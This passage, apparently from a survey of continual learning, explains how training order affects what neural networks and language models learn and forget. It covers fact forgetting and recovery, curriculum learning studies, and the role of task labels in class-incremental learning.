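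The results of the mixed training are harder to explain. It made all six datasets equally recent, so a direction that measured only recency should have stopped separating them. Instead, the accuracy of probes on the first and last datasets fell from above 90% to about 63%, and mostly stayed flat after the first few passes. With more natural aliases, such as short phrases, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. If the direction measured the average time of all exposures, that would explain why the old order survived at first, but accuracy should then have kept falling.

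Another possibility is that the direction measures how familiar an alias is to the model, which would depend on both recency and the amount of training. A direction computed from the difference between seen and unseen data also put the datasets in training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not settle the question. They suggest that the trace persists because gradient descent does not remove a difference that has no effect on the loss.

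The trace seems to be tied more to the people in the data than to individual examples. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could tell which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and could no longer do so after mixed training. The direction may have existed before the experiment, since it was roughly parallel in separate runs, which would be surprising if each run had created it from scratch. All the experiments started from already trained models of at most 8 billion weights, so they do not show whether a model trained from random weights would develop the direction.

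### Writing facts one at a time

A model can keep a trace of when it learned a fact without being able to state the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how long facts remain usable. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on one invented fact after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

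They compared two ways of training on a fact. Repeated-statement training uses the same sentence over and over in two formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different examples, which reword the fact, ask about it, describe a consequence of it or contrast it with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some asked for the fact, while others required the model to use it, for instance by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. (It would melt.)

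Just after training, models that had seen repeated statements could often recite a fact without being able to use it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that stated the fact than when graders required the correct conclusion. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

The difference was larger after twenty facts. The model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly when trained only on repeated statements, and 46% when trained only on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a version of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Three forms of distillation scored between 13% and 31%.

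To find out whether the earlier or the later training mattered, they trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, varying the two parts separately. They used 24 starting facts, with three random seeds each. The table shows accuracy on the first fact after training on all ten later ones.

| Training on the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
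| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the model learned the later facts made a difference of 37.6 points on average, while changing how it learned the first fact made a difference of only −2.4 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Learning a fact well therefore did not protect it from the training that came next.

Varied examples may preserve old facts simply because they move the weights less. Repeated steps on one sentence tend to push the weights in the same direction, while steps on varied examples partly cancel out. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. They did test whether separating the updates helps, by adding a penalty that made each LoRA update act on more nearly orthogonal inputs. The penalty cut the overlap between updates by more than half but did not clearly improve accuracy on questions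 that required using the facts, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

### Erased or out of reach

A model that no longer answers questions about a fact correctly may have lost it from its weights, or it may still hold the fact but produce a different answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks quickly relearned material they seemed to have lost, which suggests that some forgetting is a loss of access to knowledge the network still holds. O'Neill and colleagues looked for similar evidence by training a model on one fact after another and measuring, after each new fact, the probability it gave to a standard sentence stating each earlier one.

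After repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases, compared with three after training with varied examples. In those 54 cases, the fact's sentence kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained during training. About 69% of the model's wrong answers contained material from a later fact. These results are consistent with the model retaining something of the old fact but answering with a later one.

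Keeping 69% of a gain in log-probability can still mean a large loss in probability. If training raised the log-probability of a sentence by 20 and later training left 13.8 of that gain, the sentence would be about a million times more probable than before the model learned it, but about 500 times less probable than just afterwards. Some of the remaining gain could also come from the model's general practice with sentences about invented facts. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, they measured one sentence per fact and did not recover any forgotten fact from the model, so their evidence for lost access is indirect.

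The model also lost some general ability. After it was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on unrelated problems fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put a learned fact back in the prompt, it answered 77.4% of the questions that required using the fact. Most of its failures therefore came from not producing the fact rather than from being unable to reason with it.

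### Recovering a document before it returns

Recovery without further training on the old material would be stronger evidence. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) observed such recovery in repeating streams in *Reawakening knowledge*. They trained Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the sequence five times. No input contained more than one article.

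On the first pass, the loss on an article rose after the model moved on to others, as usual. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery, and measure it with a score:

recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after its previous training)

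If the loss on an article is 0.5 just after training, climbs to 2.5 and falls to 1.3 before the article returns, it has risen by 2 and fallen by 1.2, so the score is 1.2 / 2, or 60%. When the researchers shuffled the other articles on each pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

The effect was much stronger in larger models, rising sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights. It also appeared in some image models and, more weakly, in models that started from random weights. More gradient steps on each article strengthened it, while longer articles and small random changes to the text weakened it. These differences suggest that the effect depends on the model fitting each article well before moving on.

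The model also did better on the next article when the order was fixed. The table shows the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it, starting with the second pass.

| Weights in the model | Fixed order | Shuffled on each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This measures memory for a fixed set of articles, so it does not show that a repeated order would help a model with new ones.

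After four passes, training on one article lowered the loss on articles shortly before it in the sequence about as much as on those shortly after it. The model seems to have learned to treat neighbouring articles as similar, although their contents had nothing particular in common. This is simpler than learning what comes next, which is what the name "anticipatory" implies.

Yang and colleagues built a small model to show how this can happen. Each task i has one input xᵢ, which a slowly changing matrix P maps to a point Pxᵢ. A second set of weights, w, changes quickly. In the simplest version, the loss on a task is half the squared distance between Pxᵢ and w. Each training step moves the task's point a little towards w, then moves w all the way to the point. When training on a task begins, w is still at the previous task's point, so the new task's point moves towards it.

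Repeating this smooths the points along the sequence, removing sharp zigzags quickly and broad patterns slowly, so after several passes the points lie roughly on a single loop in training order. As training goes round the loop, w moves away from the first task's point and then back towards it. Yang and colleagues saw a similar shape in Pythia-1B. When they plotted its last-layer weights in three dimensions, the path formed a spiral that made one turn per pass.

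The small model forgets mostly by losing access to what it learned. The slow matrix keeps the first task's point roughly in place, and the loss rises because w has moved away from it. The language model may work the same way, but the experiment cannot establish this. Earlier passes had trained each article alongside its neighbours, so later training on the neighbours may partly reteach the model that article.

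### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, avoided this problem by training on facts that the model had never seen. They used made-up biographies of 4,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, they split the possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A took their answers from one half, and the 2,000 in set B took theirs from the other. The researchers first trained a small transformer on these biographies, then on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

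Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although the model never saw A's facts again, and then slowly declined. The collapse mostly did not affect recall of B's facts. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B instead declined slowly and steadily.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer model in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject:

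key = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is different for each, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

Because the keys overlap, a gradient step on one fact also moves the hidden states of all the others. The new answers lie in the same half, so early in training the errors on the new facts share a common part. Each old hidden state then moves at a rate of approximately

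−α × (average error on the new facts)

where the error is the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. Every old hidden state therefore shifts in the same direction, which raises the scores of the answers in B's half. A's facts still differ from one another as before, but their answers now lose to answers from the wrong half.

Normalisation makes the collapse worse but later reverses it. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies its fact has length 1, and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 3. Rescaling the state to a total length of 1 shrinks the identifying part to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The same happens to the new facts. At first this helps the model fit them, because their identifying parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their identifying parts point to the right answers and the shift weakens them, so training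 shrinks the shift. A's facts then become readable again. Without normalisation, the model never recovers them.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in the transformer. At each stage, they calculated the average change in the answer scores for all of A's facts of one kind, such as birthplaces, and subtracted it from each fact's scores. With this correction, recall of A stayed almost perfect throughout the period of the collapse, and only the slow decline remained. The correction was the same for every person, so it could not have supplied anyone's birthplace, and that information must still have been in the model.

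They then ran a similar test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The old facts were 422 facts the model already knew. The new facts were about either invented people, with randomly assigned employers and home towns, or real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases. It recovered as the model learned the facts about invented people, then slowly declined, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products.

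The explanation predicts this difference. An invented name gives no clue to its answer, so the model has to learn each new fact separately, and the common shift eventually becomes a hindrance. But the kind of product is a clue to the manufacturer, as a car model points to a carmaker, so the shift stays useful and training should not undo it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, though, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

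To test whether the old facts were still stored in the model, the researchers calculated how each weight matrix had changed during the new training and removed the strongest direction of that change. This restored most of the old facts, including those the model had not recovered after training on real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version at the same accuracy on the new ones.

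These interventions bring back correct answers without further training on the old facts, so they are much better evidence of lost access than the likelihoods O'Neill and colleagues measured. A shared shift towards the new answers could also explain why their model answered with later facts, although they did not test for this.

During the slow decline, each old hidden state also drifts in its own direction, towards the answers of the new facts whose keys it most resembles. This drift changes the differences between the old facts, so removing a common shift cannot undo it. Palit and colleagues consider this drift the truly catastrophic part of forgetting.

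The two processes can look the same in an accuracy test. With real products, recall of the old facts fell and stayed low, as it would if the model had erased them, but the model could recall most of them again after the edit. Measured forgetting also depends on when the model is tested. If forgetting is defined as the best earlier accuracy minus the current accuracy, it would be high during the collapse and lower after the recovery, even though the slow drift would have done more lasting damage by then.

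## Curriculum learning: when someone chooses the order

Training order affects what a network learns and what it keeps. Curriculum learning is an attempt to improve training by choosing that order, usually by starting with easy examples and adding harder ones, as schools do.

### A schedule from easy to hard

The standard definition comes from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the network must handle in the end. Training moves through stages λ from 0 to 1, and at each stage a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1 sets how heavily example z counts:

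Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

Q_λ is the distribution that the network trains on at stage λ. The sequence of these distributions is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, if the examples become more varied (formally, the entropy of Q_λ rises), and if every weight is 1 at the last stage, so that training ends on P.

Bengio and colleagues applied this to a small language model that learned to rank possible next words. Its training data were 631 million five-word stretches of Wikipedia, and the schedule went as follows:

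1. On the first pass, use only stretches made up entirely of the 5,000 most common words. This leaves 270 million.
2. On the second pass, allow the 10,000 most common words, which gives 370 million stretches.
3. On the third pass, allow 15,000 words.
4. From the fourth pass on, allow all 20,000 words and use every stretch.

A stretch of text has weight 0 until all its words are in the vocabulary, then weight 1 for the rest of training. A second network trained on the full vocabulary throughout. The curriculum network overtook it after about a billion updates, shortly after its own vocabulary reached full size. At the end, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without, which corresponds to a rank of about 16 instead of 17. The gain was small but statistically significant.

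In another experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. It did best when it spent 128 of the 256 epochs on the simple shapes. Because the curriculum network saw more distinct images than one trained only on the full range, Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. That network still did significantly worse than the best curriculum.

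Starting with simplified images doesn't always help. A long first phase on blurred photographs did lasting harm to Achille and colleagues' classifiers. Squares may have helped because, unlike blurred photographs, they have sharp edges, as other rectangles do.

### Who chooses the order

In curricula like these, a designer chooses the order, but the training algorithm can also choose it, using the network's current performance. In self-paced learning, the algorithm trains on examples that are easy for the current network, typically those with a loss below some threshold, and raises the threshold over time. In active learning, the algorithm selects for labelling the examples it estimates to be most informative, often from an unlabelled pool. If a network gives one photograph of a cat a 98% chance of showing a cat and another a 51% chance, self-paced learning would favour the first, while active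 learning would usually select the second.

As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues suggested choosing examples just beyond what the network can already do. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves et al. (2017) used an algorithm that chose among tasks by how fast the network was improving on each. In some cases this halved the time needed to reach satisfactory performance.

In continual learning, nobody chooses the order to help the learner.

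| | Curriculum learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the order | A designer or an algorithm, to improve learning | The world, or a benchmark's fixed or random order |
| Are all the data available beforehand? | Usually yes | No, they arrive during training |
| Do old data stay in use? | Yes under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but not in every schedule | Little or not at all |
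| What researchers measure at the end | Performance on the target data, and training speed | Performance on every task so far, and forgetting |

The network itself does not choose the order in either column. What differs is whether anyone chooses it for the network's benefit.

The last row matters because a system trained with a curriculum may not need to retain the early tasks. Li and Hiratani point out that curricula in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, mostly use simpler tasks as steps towards a single hard one. If a robot practises standing only to learn to run, nobody may check whether it can still stand. In continual learning, losing that ability would count as forgetting.

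### When curricula help

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out. Each of their curricula had three parts:

- **A score** for each image's difficulty. An image counts as easy if networks that trained without it usually classify it correctly.
- **A pacing function**, which sets how many images are in use at each step. For example, training might start with the easiest 20% and add images steadily until all are in use 80% of the way through.
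- **An order**, which could be easy first, hard first or random. In the random case the training set still grows, but difficulty plays no part.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each of three orders, training on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs for 35,200 steps (100 epochs). If 180 results differ only by random noise, the best will typically lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. To make the comparison fair, they also ran ordinary shuffled training 540 times, divided those runs into 180 groups of three, and compared the best group with the best curriculum. No curriculum was significantly better. The three orders also did about equally well, so ordering examples by difficulty made no visible difference.

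One possible reason is that networks already learn easy images first. With ordinary shuffling, convolutional networks of many designs learned the images in much the same order. Showing easy images first did not change that order, but showing hard images first did.

Curricula did help in two situations. The first was short training on CIFAR-100. Easy-first schedules gave no benefit at 17,600 steps, but they beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (five epochs) and beat it by more at 352 steps (one epoch). At 352 steps, training on a growing set of images added in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a smaller set of images.

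The second situation was bad labels. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels, and easy-first schedules did much better at every noise level. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" gets a very high difficulty score from networks trained on other images and therefore goes to the end of the schedule. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images, so the gain came more from filtering the data than from ordering them. Larger sets of food photographs gave the same overall pattern.

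Other work also suggests that a curriculum mainly saves time. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, a curriculum sped up learning but barely changed final performance. The benefit depended on having a small useful signal among many irrelevant variations, and in some settings both easy-first and hard-first orders helped. Poor tuning can also make a curriculum look better than it is. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) reports that, in every properly tuned setting, the Adam optimizer did as well or better without a curriculum. Some schedules that raised the examples' weights during training, without any sensible choice of examples, worked about as well as learned curricula.

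### Curricula for language models

Language models usually train on each text only once, and much of the text is noisy. These conditions resemble the two in which Wu and colleagues found gains. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion weights. In one experiment, they sorted 10 billion tokens of text from least to most diverse vocabulary. The resulting model needed 17.9% fewer steps than one trained on shuffled text, and its best score was 1.8% higher. Most of the curricula were ahead of shuffled text early in training, but the gap narrowed by the end.

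Some of that gain could come from which texts the model saw early, whatever their order. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the texts that a curriculum had used before its best point, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. This model beat the ordinary baseline but not the ordered version, so both the choice of texts and their order contributed. A curriculum also worked well as a warm-up, and models that had started with one were 2.6% to 3.5% ahead after 10 billion further tokens of shuffled text.

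Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer. They gave Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights 300 billion tokens each, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores:

- the average age at which people learn the words in a text;
- the average frequency of the words;
- verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A text with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 5.

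Each curriculum ran from low scores to high. For word frequency, this put rare words first, the opposite of the Wikipedia schedule. The order still went roughly from easy to hard for the models, because much of the low-scoring text was computer code, which they predict well. All three scores correlated positively with the models' average loss on a text (0.62 to 0.76).

To see whether order changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 statistics of the weights at many points in training. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a few phases. The models went through the same phases in the same sequence under all four orders and differed only in how long they spent in each. For example, they spent longer in the second phase under the frequency curriculum and longer in the third under the other two curricula. This analysis used the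 14-million-weight models and only five phases, so it could miss finer differences.

Order did affect how stable training was in small models. In models of up to 70 million weights, gradients varied more from batch to batch when the text was shuffled. Late in training, the loss of small models trained on shuffled text rose again, and the output layer came to rely on a few dominant directions. The sorted runs largely avoided this problem. It did not appear in runs of 60 billion tokens or fewer. The differences between shuffled and sorted runs had mostly disappeared at 410 million weights, and they were also small in a pair of models with a billion weights.

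Accuracy on grammar tests shows a similar trend. The table compares two of the curricula with shuffled text on the tests where each curriculum differed most clearly from shuffled text.

| Weights in the model | Wh-questions, sorted by verb variation | Wh-questions, shuffled | Superlatives, sorted by word frequency | Superlatives, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
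| 31 million | 74.2% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| 70 million | 77.5% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| 160 million | 76.2% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| 410 million | 82.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

Sorting by verb variation helped the three smallest models with wh-questions, while sorting by frequency often hurt performance on superlatives. Elgaar and Amiri picked these tests because the gaps were large, so typical effects are smaller.

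The study does not show whether difficulty caused any of these effects, because its training text came from very different sources and sorting by a language score also sorts the sources. The frequency curriculum put most of the code and programming questions early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Sorting the texts within each source would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variation order for a 31-million-weight model, which removed its late advantage in accuracy. Direction therefore mattered in that case, but reversing the order of difficulty also reversed the order of the sources.

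Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, scored each text by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the data. Sorting by this score often beat random order, but neither ascending nor descending order was consistently better than the other. They suspect that the gain came from putting similar texts in the same batch.

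### Forgetting inside a curriculum

Under Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum, every example stays in use once it has entered training. A single pass through a dataset sorted from easy to hard doesn't meet this definition, because the easy examples drop out as the hard ones come in. The training data then changes over time, much as in continual learning, and the network can forget what it learned from the easy examples.

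El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained small language models on 96 artificial languages that differed in word order. The curriculum had six stages, one for each sentence length from three to eight words. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, they drew 5% of each stage's data from each earlier length. The third stage, for instance, had 5% three-word sentences, 5% four-word sentences and 90% five-word sentences.

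The results were mixed, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On new sentences of three to eight words, the curriculum raised perplexity for all three types of network. For example, a transformer's perplexity rose from 41.8 to 50.2 on languages with subject-object-verb order. On sentences of 11 to 20 words in the same languages, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a built-in memory) improved from 131.9 to 113.8, but a simpler recurrent network got worse, from 91.8 to 102.9.

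Eight-word sentences made up 75% of the last stage but only a sixth of the short test, which may explain why the models did worse on that test. El-Naggar and colleagues did not compare their curriculum with one without the 5% shares, so they did not measure how much forgetting those shares prevented.

Schoenegger and colleagues compared schedules that went through all the data in every epoch with schedules that moved from one stage to the next without going back. Those that never went back did worse overall. In the Llama models, the worst of them scored 3.1 to 5.0 points below random order. There were exceptions, including a hand-made schedule that raised the accuracy of another type of model by 11.8 points on one dataset. The stages also differed in their mix of sources, so forgetting may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

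Similar problems arise in reinforcement learning for writing code. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two faults in training on one difficulty level at a time: the jump to harder problems destabilises training, and the model forgets what it learned at the easier levels. It proposes drawing each batch from several levels, with a setting that controls the current level's share.

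A sorted dataset is also hard to extend. Zhang and colleagues note that adding new data means sorting everything again, and that a model already trained on the hard texts cannot go back and see a new easy text in its proper place. They therefore recommend starting with the curriculum and then switching to shuffled data.

### Streams that nobody chose

Rules for ordering tasks, such as spreading similar tasks apart, require a designer who has all the tasks and can rearrange them. Bell and Lawrence explicitly assume that "we are free to choose the next task". Sweeney's method for predicting the better order needs gradients from both datasets before training on either. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes always choosing the next task that overlaps least with those already learned, but notes that outside factors sometimes determine the order.

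A learner on such a stream doesn't know which tasks will follow, so it could work out that another order would have been better only after training on the earlier tasks. The rules are still useful to researchers. Bell and Lawrence observe that researchers rarely report the exact task order with benchmark results, so a method may look good partly because its order was favourable. Testing the method on several orders would reveal this.

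A learner can still postpone training. In the earlier three-task example, moving B to the end cut the error to about a third of what the order A, B, C gave. A learner that receives A, B and C in turn could store B's data, train on C when it arrives and then return to B. But this requires storage, and the learner cannot do B in the meantime. It also has to guess that something like C is coming.

A small buffer can make similar changes without anyone planning the order. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 photographs. Each new photograph replaces one drawn at random, and the network trains on the one removed. If 5,000 cats arrive and then 5,000 dogs, the buffer holds only cats when the first dog arrives. After k dogs, the share of cats left is about e^(−k/1000), which is 37% after 1,000 dogs, 5% after 3,000 and under 1% after 5,000. The buffer makes the change from cats to dogs gradual, but training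 still ends almost entirely on dogs.

Replay avoids this by keeping old examples after the network has trained on them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying a language model's original training data greatly reduces forgetting during later training. When those data are unavailable, text generated by the model works equally well. Even with replay, a small model whose capacity was filled by its first training may be unable to learn new information without overwriting the old.

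Replay also restores some of the designer's control over the order of training data, since the learner can decide which stored examples to use and when. According to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), several replay methods borrow from curriculum learning and select examples by their estimated difficulty. These methods can select only from data that have already arrived.

Agents that partly determine their own stream fall between these cases. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) describes intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for making progress in learning and so encourages it to explore. A robot with such a reward would leave a room where it has stopped improving and try another, which resembles active learning. An agent rewarded only for completing its task also shapes its stream, but not in order to learn. If it finds one route that works,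 it may keep taking it and collect little data about others.

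## What a task label tells the learner

A data stream may have its tasks marked even if nobody ordered the data to help the learner. Most benchmarks mark tasks in two ways. At test time, a task label narrows the possible answers. During training, a task boundary marks when to protect what the network has learned, before new data overwrite it. A learner can have either kind of help without the other, and each prevents a different failure.

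### Three tests on the same digits

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) tested networks in three ways on Split MNIST, which presents the ten digits in pairs.

- **Task-incremental learning.** The network receives an image and its task label. If the image is a 2 and the label stands for the pair 2 and 3, the network only has to choose between those two.
- **Domain-incremental learning.** The network receives no label and has to answer whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair. With the pairs in numerical order, this means telling even digits from odd ones. The network does not need to know which pair the digit belongs to.
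- **Class-incremental learning.** The network receives no label and has to name the digit, so it chooses among all ten.

In task-incremental learning, the learner always knows which task it is doing, as a musician who plays several instruments knows which one they are playing. Learning to drive in new kinds of weather is domain-incremental, because the actions stay the same while the conditions change. Learning to recognise more and more animals is class-incremental.

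Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained the same kind of network on one pair of digits after another in all three scenarios, changing only the output layer between scenarios. The tasks were marked during training. The table shows average accuracy over all ten digits at the end of training. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving the same answers as an older copy of itself. Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitations of old digits.

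| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| All data shuffled together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

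With a task label, all four protective methods score within a percentage point of training on shuffled data. Without it, the methods that replay old digits still do well, but elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting do little better in class-incremental learning than no protection. A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits scores 20%.

The results were similar on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. With the label, elastic weight consolidation scored 76.3% and storing images scored 76.4%. In class-incremental learning, they scored 8.2% and 37.6%. Generative replay fell to 9.7% in class-incremental learning, so it depends on how well the second network can imitate the data, which is much harder for photographs than for digits.

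A learner that always has the task label can avoid forgetting by training a small separate network for each task and using the label to pick one. A high score with the label is therefore less impressive than it seems. On CIFAR-100, separate networks with the same total number of weights scored 76.8%, slightly more than either elastic weight consolidation or replaying stored images.

### Which task, and which class within it

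Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, explain what a class-incremental learner has to do without the label. If no input belongs to two tasks, the probability of a class is a product:

P(class | image) = P(class | image, task) × P(task | image)

The probability that an image belongs to a class is the probability that it belongs to the task containing that class, multiplied by the probability of the class within that task. A task label identifies the task, so task-incremental learning requires only the second probability.

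Suppose the image is a 2. The network gives a probability of 0.60 to the image being in the pair 2 and 3, and a probability of 0.95 to it being a 2 if it is in that pair. The probability of the right answer is then 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. If the network became certain within the pair, this would rise only to 0.60. If it instead gave the pair a probability of 0.95, the probability of the right answer would rise to about 0.90.

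Kim and colleagues proved that a class-incremental model is good exactly when both factors are good. The result applies to any trained model, even one that never calculates the factors separately.

They also tested HAT (hard attention to the task), which learns which units each task needs and protects them from later training. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, HAT classified 84.0% of images correctly with the task label and 41.1% without it. If HAT classifies an image correctly without the label, it would also do so with the label. So it chose the right task for 41.1 / 84.0, or 49%, of the images it could classify correctly when given the label. HAT forgets almost nothing, so forgetting cannot explain a drop this large.

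### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

To choose the task, a network has to determine, for each task, whether the image resembles that task's data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to its task. For an image from task 1, the first detector gives 0.9 and the other two give 0.3 each. Dividing 0.9 by the total gives task 1 a probability of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. If the other two detectors had given 0.05 each, the result would have been 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.90. The first detector gives 0.9 in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the other two.

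Kim and colleagues proved that good detectors for every task yield a good choice of task, and vice versa. Ordinary classifiers make poor detectors because their training does not require them to recognise unfamiliar inputs. If a network has learned only cats and dogs and its output probabilities must add up to 1, it divides them between cat and dog even when the image shows a frog.

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues trained each of HAT's tasks with CSI, a method that teaches a network to treat rotated copies of its training images as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0% with the label and from 41.1% to 63.3% without it. The share of images assigned to the right task, calculated as before, rose from 49% to 69%. The combined method stored no old images but beat the best replay method in the comparison, which stored 2,000 and scored 53.7%.

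### Classes that never meet in training

Protecting old weights does not teach a network to choose between tasks. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers, and each class has a pair of weights. To score a class, the network multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the two products. It then picks the class with the highest score. Classes 0 and 1 form the first task and have weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second task leaves these weights unchanged and adds classes 2 and 3, with weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

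| Input | Right class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

With a task label, the model compares only the two scores from the right task and gets all four inputs right. Without the label, it compares all four scores and gets every input wrong, even though the weights from the first task are unchanged.

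To fix the first row, training would have to make the score for class 0 higher than the score for class 3 on the input (−1, 1). No gradient step could compare the two scores, because class 3 had no weights yet during the first task and the input was no longer available during the second.

The same problem affects the features a network learns. In another of Lesort and colleagues' examples, the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough to solve both tasks, so neither teaches the network to tell cats from dogs. Weight protection then preserves a network that can't do so.

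If all of a network's outputs compete from the start, then while it trains on the digits 2 and 3, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of 2 and 3 for every image, because no batch contains a 0 or a 1. This is probably why unprotected networks end up recognising only the last pair of digits they trained on.

Replay solves the problem by putting old and new classes in the same batch. Another solution is to compare classes only at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested a generative classifier, which trains a separate model of each class and picks the class whose model fits the image best. In class-incremental learning, it scored 93.8% on the digits without ever training on two classes together. On CIFAR-100 it scored 46.8%, the best of any method they tested and close to the 49.8% from training on all classes at once.

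### Newer results without the label

Later methods have closed much of the gap, largely by predicting the task more accurately. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an ordinary detector of unfamiliar inputs has to allow for any input, while a class-incremental learner only has to allow for inputs from its other tasks. Their method, TPL, uses stored examples from those tasks to score how typical an image is of one task compared with the others.

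The comparison matters because an image can be typical of one task and even more typical of another. Suppose a feature is centred on 0 in both tasks but varies ten times as much in task 1 as in task 2. Then 0 is the most typical value for task 1, but it is ten times as likely under task 2.

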